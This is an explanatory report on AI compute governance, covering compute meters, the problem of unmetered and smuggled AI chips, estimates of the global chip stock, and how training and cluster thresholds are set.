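# Unmetered Computing Hardware and the Coverage Problem in AI Compute Governance

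## What compute meters measure and why coverage matters

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months. A government that knows where those processors are and how they are being used therefore knows a good deal about who is building such systems. Many proposals rely on compute meters, which are features inside a chip, or devices attached to it, that record the chip's activity in a form an outsider can check. A meter covers only the chip that carries it, so a developer could do restricted work on unmetered machines and permitted work on metered ones, whose readings would still be accurate. The coverage problem is the task of bringing enough of the world's capable hardware under some kind of check that evading the rules in this way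 is no longer useful.

### Why governments might regulate hardware

A government can test finished AI models only if it knows about them, and even developers struggle to establish many properties of their own models. Many rules would still include such tests, which look more direct than measuring computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, starts from the difficulty of establishing a model's properties and gives five reasons to oversee AI through computing power. First, developers cannot do without it, and the amount used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, the hardware fills buildings that outsiders can notice. Third, an authority can withhold chips more easily than data sets or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Fourth, computing capacity can be counted. Fifth, few firms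 make or own the hardware, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also compares chips with other things a government might count. Accounting for all electricity would be far more intrusive than accounting for chips, because electricity has so many other uses. Chips are also easier to find than stored data and code, which take up so little space that searching for them would be hopeless.

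The argument weakens with time. Chips get faster and more numerous, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so each year smaller clusters can achieve a given capability. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot stop any fixed capability from spreading indefinitely. They think it could let governments monitor development near the frontier, so that they understand new capabilities and prepare for them before they spread. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes more pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. It still judges that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after a few years of serious work. Training across scattered sites would make coverage harder, because small sites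 would matter as well as large ones.

### Chips, operations and thresholds

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a set of AI chips that one party controls and uses together. A data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters.

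A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training, though real training runs achieve well under that peak. Analysts add up the capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, so two chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

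A training-compute threshold is a total number of FLOP, counted over a model's whole training, above which a rule applies. The rule may require the developer to report the training, obtain a licence for it, or refrain from it. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the total is only a proxy for danger, and Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on operations may fail to capture the harm a policy is meant to prevent. Proposals also disagree on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements. Four of them set a level above which training would be illegal, and the levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of those four also cap a cluster's speed in FLOP/s, a limit that applies to the hardware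 regardless of what it is running.

### Three kinds of meter

In writing on verification, the prover is the party that operates the chips and declares how it used them, and the verifier is the party that checks the declaration. Both terms come from computer security. A prover may be a company that answers to a regulator or a state that answers to other states.

On-chip features record a computation on the chip that runs it. One such feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then log the chip's work and sign certificates that tie a model to the code and data that produced it. A network tap is a separate device that copies a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or single chips. The verifier compares this sample with the traffic that the declared job should have generated. Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power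 draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions, from which the verifier estimates the total calculation the chips did.

Of these designs, on-chip features give the fullest view, but the verifier must trust the same chip to do the work and to report on it, and Baker and colleagues call the security record of such features mixed at best. Hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors don't require the verifier to trust the chip, and some versions could be added to chips already in use, but the verifier must infer the work from outside. A brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that add-on power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot confirm what a computation contains. It also reports that expert opinion on hardware-based verification between states ranges from feasible in two years for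 tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Whether the meters can work is thus an open engineering question. Coverage is a separate question that would remain even if every meter were perfect.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should include. A company that lists five data centres and describes each one accurately has made a correct declaration. If it owns a sixth, the declaration is incomplete, and checks at the five listed sites, however thorough, will not establish that the sixth exists.

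Both terms come from nuclear inspection, where the difference between them had serious consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts these checks on all its nuclear material. In practice, inspectors compared a state's reports of its stocks and flows with what they found at each facility, used seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits, and drew conclusions one facility at a time.

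Iraq had an agreement of this kind, but it also ran a secret weapons programme until 1991. The programme came to light only after the Gulf War that year. According to the IAEA's (2007) history of its safeguards, it centred on the same site where inspectors routinely examined declared material. The location matters for data centre rules because inspectors can miss undeclared work even at a site they regularly visit.

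Two other cases from the same years suggest that checking completeness takes the state's cooperation. In North Korea, the IAEA found inconsistencies between the state's declarations and the evidence from inspections and other sources. It asked for access to places where it might have resolved them, and the government refused. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear devices before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and it cooperated closely with inspectors afterwards. This allowed the IAEA to reconstruct the history of the entire weapons programme and check the declarations for completeness as well as correctness.

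The IAEA responded to these failures with Programme 93+2, a multi-year effort to make safeguards address whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme ended in May 1997, when the agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts the protocol must report more about its nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places.

The protocol changed inspectors' legal authority less than one might expect. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, an article defending the agency's authority, describes the earlier view of what inspectors were entitled to check as conventional but ill-founded. According to a safeguards document on the website of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the original agreements already gave the agency the authority to verify completeness but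 only limited tools, and the protocol added more. For AI rules, this implies that a legal right to a complete declaration achieves little without the means to look for what is missing. AI verifiers would also lack one of the nuclear inspectors' best tools, because a swab can pick up particles left by work with uranium, while a chip leaves nothing comparable outside its building.

### What a verifier has to establish

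Baker and colleagues apply the same distinction to computing and divide the verifier's task into four subgoals. If all four are met, a prover cannot have broken the rule with a large amount of computing. The division rests more on logic than on evidence, so it matters less that their paper, a RAND working paper, came out before formal peer review.

Two of the subgoals concern work the prover has declared. The verifier must establish that the work happened as described and that it obeys the rule, since a prover might honestly declare a training run that lacked a required safety test. The remaining subgoals concern work the prover has not declared. The verifier must establish that declared clusters did only the declared work and that no undeclared clusters exist, either in separate buildings or inside data centres the verifier already knows about.

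The kinds of meter contribute unequally.

| What the verifier must establish | On-chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors | Other technical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Yes | Yes | No | Rerunning samples of the work on trusted chips |
| Declared work obeys the rule | Yes | No | No | Testing declared models and data on separate trusted chips |
| Declared clusters did no undeclared work | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
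| No undeclared clusters exist | No | No | No | Tracing chips from factory to disposal; chips or servers that refuse forbidden work |

Together, meters serve three of the four subgoals. They don't help find undeclared clusters, because the verifier has no readings from those clusters to examine. For that search, Baker and colleagues turn to a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who was responsible for each chip. They also consider human sources, such as whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could help with every subgoal, but their reliability is hard to judge in advance.

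Building chips with locks that block forbidden work would reduce the number of chips a verifier must find, but the verifier would still have to search for chips without locks. If nobody could disable the locks, an undeclared cluster of locked chips would be harmless. Baker and colleagues include this option, but they point out that it first needs a less technical stage, in which the verifier tracks down chip factories and perhaps older clusters. A factory outside the scheme could go on making chips without locks, and chips made before the scheme have none.

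Strength in three subgoals cannot make up for weakness in the fourth. A prover who wants to break the rule will choose whichever route is least likely to lead to detection, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four chances:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

Suppose the checks on metered sites each catch a violation 95% of the time, while searches for undeclared clusters succeed 20% of the time. A careful violator would use an undeclared cluster and be caught about 20% of the time, and better meters that raised the 95% to 99% would not change that figure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge limits to this approximation. A hidden cluster costs far more than a false log entry, so some violators may falsify logs despite the higher risk of being caught. A prover might also combine a little unreported work at a metered site with a small hidden cluster, keeping each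 below the level of concern. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the limit for each subgoal at half the limit for the whole.

### New chips and existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the problem into three tasks, according to where the chips are. The first is to keep chips in monitored facilities within the rule. The second is to ensure that all new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities when they leave the factory. The third is to find all existing chips above the threshold that are outside the regime, and either monitor or dismantle them. The first task covers everything that meters do in Baker and colleagues' scheme. The second and third divide the search for undeclared clusters between new chips and existing ones.

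That separation is useful because the tasks differ in difficulty and duration. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so a verifier may be able to track new ones from the start. The verifier would then need to search for existing chips only at the beginning of an agreement, rather than continually searching for new ones that had escaped monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus mostly on chips already under monitoring, and they expect the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable first as thresholds fall. Without that search, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, so legal and commercial obstacles could limit monitoring sooner, and it excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors.

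### The coverage equation

The whole stock of hardware can be set out as a sum, with every term in H100-equivalents:

**all capable chips = metered + verifiably switched off + destroyed + deliberately exempt + unaccounted**

The left-hand side is every chip ever made that could do the regulated work. Metered chips carry a working meter that the verifier can check. Verifiably switched-off chips still exist, but the verifier has continuing evidence that they are idle; Koopmanschap and Barten would use this option wherever monitoring cannot give enough assurance. Chips count as destroyed only if there is proof of destruction. Exempt chips are those the rule-maker knows about and allows to run without a meter, for example because they are too slow or because their owners hold too few. Registered chips still waiting for a meter are also exempt, because they are allowed to run in the meantime.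 Unaccounted chips are all the rest.

Nobody can count that last group directly, so the verifier has to subtract the other four from an estimate of the total. A chip registry would supply most of the figures, but any error in the total would cause an equal error in the result. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think many of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A 5% error in the total would be about a million chips, as many as the verifier is trying to find.

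A hypothetical case shows how the unaccounted term makes accurate meters insufficient. Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence. A company owns 20,000 H100s. It keeps 16,000 in a registered data centre, each with a meter, and 4,000 in an undeclared building. In use, each chip achieves 40% of its peak speed, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.

Over 90 days the registered site performs about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company uses this computation to answer customers' queries with an existing model and to carry out several training runs, each far below the threshold, and it declares all of it. The verifier reruns samples of the work and gets the same results. The network logs match the declared jobs, and the power readings show no unexplained computation. Meanwhile the 4,000 undeclared chips train a single model at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. On the 73rd day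 that model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which breaks the rule even though every meter reading is accurate and every statement in the company's declaration is true.

The company metered 80% of its chips, but the percentage is a poor guide to the danger. A firm with 1,000 chips and the same 80% would have 200 left over, and those would need almost four years to reach the threshold. At the scale of the world stock, even 99% coverage would leave about 200,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and one party could link them all at the same efficiency, they would need a day and a half. The rule-maker therefore needs a limit on the number of unaccounted chips that any one party could assemble:

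largest tolerable number = threshold in FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × days available)

With the figures above, a violator with 90 days needs about 3,200 chips, and one with a year needs about 800. Exempt chips count towards the same limit if one party could gather enough of them into a cluster.

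## Which hardware lies outside the meters

The coverage equation begins with every chip able to do the regulated work. The best public estimate of that total comes from Epoch AI, whose *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million in operation, because newly sold chips take time to install. Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million chips, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.

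Anyone compiling a list of machines needs the number of physical chips, which a total in H100-equivalents doesn't give. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by peak 8-bit speed. By that measure, an Nvidia B200, from the generation after the H100, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and an A100, from the generation before, counts as about a third of one. The roughly one million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for could therefore be 400,000 B200s or three million A100s.

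### Who owns the stock

Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to seven companies, but it did not track individual chips. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, it started with reported revenue, applied analysts' estimates of each big customer's share, and compared the result with what some of those customers spent. It estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's AI computing. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 850,000, and the AI developer xAI had about 550,000.

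Of the remaining 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to everyone else. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of the 3.36 million, which means that much of this hardware is simply unlisted, and a regulator could learn a good deal about it by asking the companies.

Knowing who owns the hardware also doesn't show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite facilities housing 15% of the stock. Epoch AI has since extended its database of data centres and put its coverage at 45% of deployed capacity in November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. On the central estimate, this database, the best-known public list, still lacks locations for more than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

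All these totals go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, which implies additions of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, and quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the year would add about 33 million and the total would pass 50 million. One of the newer counts, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is consistent with this extrapolation. It puts Google's TPU shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

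The total also leaves out gaming GPUs, chips for self-driving cars, Nvidia's own inventory (worth $21 billion at the end of 2025), and the processors that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, of which Meta has installed hundreds of thousands. It does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that typically extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction for a given chip and period. Some of those errors cancel in the sum, but a verifier is unlikely to know the total within 5%.

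### What each kind of work needs

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed. Memory and interconnect, the links over which chips exchange data, often decide whether a given machine is useful.

A model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training with the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips hold the parameter, its latest correction and a running record of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, which takes 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each or 47 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less memory. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the same model occupies 35 gigabytes and fits on one H100 or two gaming cards.

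Large training runs also split their data among many groups of chips, which must combine their corrections after each step. For this model the corrections come to about 140 gigabytes. H100s in one server, at 450 gigabytes a second, would send them in about a third of a second. Gaming cards in ordinary slots, at 32 gigabytes a second, would take more than four seconds, and two buildings joined by a gigabit internet line would take almost 19 minutes. Developers can cut this traffic by synchronising less often, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect such low-bandwidth methods to make consumer GPUs and scattered hardware more useful.

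Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is less demanding than the initial training run. A developer can freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Producing the attempts is inference and can easily be split among separate clusters, but the learning step still needs closely linked chips.

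| Hardware without meters | Large training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips already sold | Good in large clusters | Good | Good | Good |
| Clusters below the threshold | Poor unless linked | Good | Good for making attempts, limited for learning | Good |
| Consumer GPUs | Poor | Good for small models and add-ons | Useful mainly for making attempts | Good for small or compressed models |
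| Clusters declared as non-AI | Good if they use AI chips and fast links | Good | Good | Good |
| Smuggled chips | Good where one user gathers enough | Good | Good | Good |
| Chips from unmonitored factories | Possible, with weaker chips | Good | Good | Varies with memory |

### Chips already sold

Chips made before metering is required have no meter unless someone adds one later, so nearly all existing chips will be unmetered when a requirement takes effect. There will be more of these chips by the time a requirement could start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and four more years to deploy it widely.

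After that, the older chips' share of all computing falls as new chips are added. If additions keep rising 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has a working meter, that share is 40% after one year and 16% after two. The old machines themselves go out of service much more slowly. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia data-centre chip at three to six years, and many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

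These chips can do every kind of regulated work, because companies bought many of them for that purpose. They are also more scattered than lists of famous clusters suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation in 2024, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's index, counts about 461,000 in the clusters it tracks.

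### Clusters below the threshold

Some clusters go unmetered because the rule exempts them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals that would require monitoring or a licence for clusters above a threshold, which ranged from 16 H100s to the speed of about 1,000 H100s. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much computing capacity is in clusters below any of these thresholds. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with smaller or unknown owners are a poor guide, because that group includes some large holdings. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025.

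How much a small cluster matters depends heavily on the task. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, so they would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a common training threshold. One of the proposals also forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, and the same 100 chips would reach that limit in a month.

Some fine-tuning needs so little computing that no threshold could catch it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, weakened a model's safeguards. Metering could not have registered this as unusual activity even on a covered chip, so exempting small clusters makes little difference for such work.

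### Consumer GPUs and other processors

A metering rule has to define an AI chip, and hardware outside that definition goes unmetered however many operations it performs. Gaming GPUs are the largest obvious group. Epoch AI's total does not include them, so their combined computing power is unknown. Revenue is only a weak guide, but data-centre products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's sales since 2024, leaving less than a fifth for games, cars and everything else.

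Gaming GPUs are poorly suited to large training runs because their memory and interconnect are limited, but Gomes observes that they already work well for inference. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models at home, and the Hugging Face website hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A rule on inference that ignored consumer hardware would therefore miss existing activity, while a rule on frontier training that ignored it would miss much less.

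Specialised processors are harder to classify. According to Air Street Press, Groq's chips are being used for fast inference and Cerebras's for very large single-wafer systems. A definition based only on Nvidia products, or only on training performance, could miss them.

Chipmakers can also lawfully design around definitions. The United States limited exports of fast AI chips to China, and Nvidia developed the H20 to fit within the limits. The H20 performs 8-bit operations at about 15% of an H100's rate, but it reads its memory slightly faster, which suits inference. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth before a new licence requirement halted sales in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these chips as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which understates what they can do when running models. The same problem affects the world total. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference,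 in which models work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold.

### Clusters declared as non-AI

Climate models, drug research and financial simulation use large clusters too. Some of these clusters contain the same chips as AI data centres, or closely related ones. For example, AMD's MI300A is part of the company's AI chip family but is tailored mainly for scientific computing, and national laboratories use it. A rule that covered only clusters declared to be for AI would miss such machines. Those with fast links, which scientific supercomputers usually have, could train large models without much modification.

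No source estimates how much AI-capable hardware its owners declare for other purposes. Power readings alone would not be enough to determine the amount. Ansari describes software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity. It has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who try to fool it.

Most of these declarations are presumably honest, but a cluster's purpose can change in an afternoon without any change to its chips. A definition based on what the hardware can do would cover scientific machines, though it would also mean metering many laboratories that never train a large model.

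### Diverted and smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have supplied part of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in violation of these controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The chips were sold normally before someone diverted them, so the world total already includes them, most likely among the 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners.

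Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press reports described as leaving legitimate channels, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each one handles. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, with wide ranges that largely overlap.

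Two earlier estimates support the same conclusion. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, and the other is from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The table gives medians and 90% intervals in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
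| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. That model relies on limited evidence about dealers. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

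The tally of cases has a different weakness, in that two cases make up almost 90% of it. In the larger, a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. The other case rests on reporting by Bloomberg, which found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites located the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

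Other prosecutions are far smaller. According to Gomes, by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, a company that appears to be part of the same case, and its plea deal indicates that those chips reached China. Other cases suggest a price of about $25,000 per chip, so $160 million would buy more than 6,000. The dollar totals in these announcements can therefore imply many more chips than are confirmed to have arrived. Epoch AI's list also includes about 1,600 H100-equivalents in a case against ALX Solutions and 400 A100s in one involving Janford Realtor.

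The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling is never discovered. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs records provide a partial independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the gap consisted of hardware like that in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents on this route alone.

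Smuggled chips are well suited to all the regulated kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation. They can support a large training run only if enough of them end up together. Dealers told the *New York Times* of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000. Epoch AI's list also includes a single order of 2,400, three-quarters of the 3,200 that could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

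Such chips are missing only to the American authorities. Selling them inside China is legal, so a Chinese registry could in principle list every one.

### New chips from unmonitored factories

Old chips eventually wear out, but a factory outside the scheme adds new ones every month. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex to hide. The practical problem is known factories in states that decline to join the scheme.

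Chips from China's Huawei are the main example of unmetered hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes about 400,000 of the country's 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Nvidia's official sales, which leaves roughly 700,000, nearly all of them Huawei's. Rated speed probably overstates these chips' actual performance, but they can still form large clusters. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1.475 million for Colossus 2.

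Analysts can estimate Huawei's output from outside the company, but a producer they had not heard of would be missing from both the estimated total and the registry. Subtracting the registered total from the estimate would therefore not show that producer's hardware.

### When work moves to unmetered chips

The size of these classes sets a limit on how much work could avoid the meters. How much actually moves depends on cost. Metering adds the expense of the device and its upkeep, and it exposes the operator to the risk of leaked secrets, delays and refused permission. An operator who cares only about money will switch when:

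**price of unmetered computing + (chance of detection × penalty) < price of metered computing + cost of metering + cost of exposure**

A forbidden project would lose all its value if exposed, because the verifier would stop it, while exposure is only a nuisance for permitted work.

When some buyers cannot get hardware legally, they pay smugglers perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer needs 3,200 H100s, which cost $96 million at $30,000 each, and would earn $150 million more from a forbidden model than from permitted work on the same chips. If unmetered chips cost 1.5 times as much, the developer pays an extra $48 million and still gains $102 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $408 million to remove the incentive. If unmetered chips cost no more than metered ones, it would have to exceed $600 million.

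A scarcity of unmetered chips helps deter evasion, but these chips would not be scarce in the first years of a metering rule, when almost every chip in the world would be unmetered and most would be legal to own. A rule that applied only to new chips would also raise the value of old ones and give owners a reason to keep them longer, much as emission standards for new cars can prolong the lives of old cars.

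Some of that would be innocent drift, as when a company uses new metered chips for training and moves its older ones to answering customers' queries. The evidence for drift is indirect, since Epoch AI's sales data do not track retirements. Epoch's model of CoreWeave assumes that the company will retire no chips in 2026 because demand for older generations remains strong. Drift matters mainly because it preserves a large unmetered stock that somebody could later use for other purposes.

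No government has yet run a metering regime, so the evidence of deliberate shifting comes from export controls. After the H20 was restricted in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips within about three months, and buyers especially wanted the B200. If hardware were merely drifting out of coverage, buyers would not rush for the newest model. The yearly totals are weaker evidence. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing tripled between 2024 and 2025, but new computing worldwide grew 2.7-fold, so smuggling's share rose only slightly.

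Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives activity out of sight. Some of the evidence for this is only loosely relevant. A survey found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools, but it concerned office software. Public models would probably have multiplied even without restrictions. The smuggling cases are better evidence, but they arose under a ban. A metering rule would let buyers obtain the same chips legally, so developers doing permitted work would have much less reason to look elsewhere, provided that the meters were cheap and protected developers' confidential information.

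## Setting thresholds for chips and clusters

Before choosing a threshold, a rule-maker has to decide how much missing computing to tolerate. Nuclear inspectors face the same decision about uranium and plutonium. The IAEA uses a measure called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors plan their work so that they would probably notice the loss of one significant quantity, rather than trying to account for every gram. They aim to notice a loss within about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within about a year for low-enriched uranium.

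### How much missing computing matters

Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold in much the same way, as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The analogy needs one change, because a bomb uses up its plutonium and a training run doesn't use up its chips. A small cluster can eventually do as many operations as a large one, so the rule-maker also has to consider how long the missing chips could run:

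**time = training limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)**

At 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice), 10,000 H100-equivalents with a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s each perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in total, or 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

Solving the formula for the number of chips gives the limit on unaccounted chips that was introduced with the coverage equation. This limit is the compute version of a significant quantity. The table shows how many H100-equivalents one party would need to reach each compute limit in a given time.

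| Training limit | In 30 days | In 90 days | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 970 | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,700 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 97,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 970,000 | 320,000 | 80,000 |

The right column depends on how long an undeclared cluster could run before somebody found it. Nobody knows that in advance, but there is a limit on how long a run is worth continuing. While chips, algorithms and budgets improve, a developer who starts later with better ones eventually overtakes a developer who started early. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from earlier work by Epoch AI:

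**longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)**

Each term is a continuous yearly rate, so threefold yearly growth counts as about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Computing per dollar has recently grown 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training algorithms threefold, and spending on leading models 3.5-fold. At those rates, the longest useful training run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a strict international agreement these would grow by only 6%, 50% and 3% a year, respectively, which would raise the limit to 740 days.

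A successful agreement would therefore reduce the significant quantity. A violator needs about 2,100 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in four and a half months, but only about 400 to reach it in 740 days. Longer runs also give inspectors and informants more time to detect them, so some violators would choose runs well short of the maximum length.

Assumptions about the chips change the result almost as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the same chips would take five years.

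A rule therefore has to specify how to count operations. Scher and colleagues would count a training run's operations either in the format the developer uses or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. Developers then could not make a run look smaller by using less precise arithmetic.

### The proposed limits compared

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Their draft agreement sets the lowest limits of any leading proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with three others: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The United States also had reporting thresholds under Executive Order 14110,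 which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025.

| Proposal or rule | Training limit (FLOP) | Cluster limit | Cluster limit in H100-equivalents | Time for a cluster at the limit to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitored above 10²², banned above 10²⁴ | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 5 years to the ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁵ | None given | | |
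| Miotti and colleagues | Licence above 10²⁵, banned above 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, banned above 10¹⁹ | 100 and 10,000 | 8 years for either pair |
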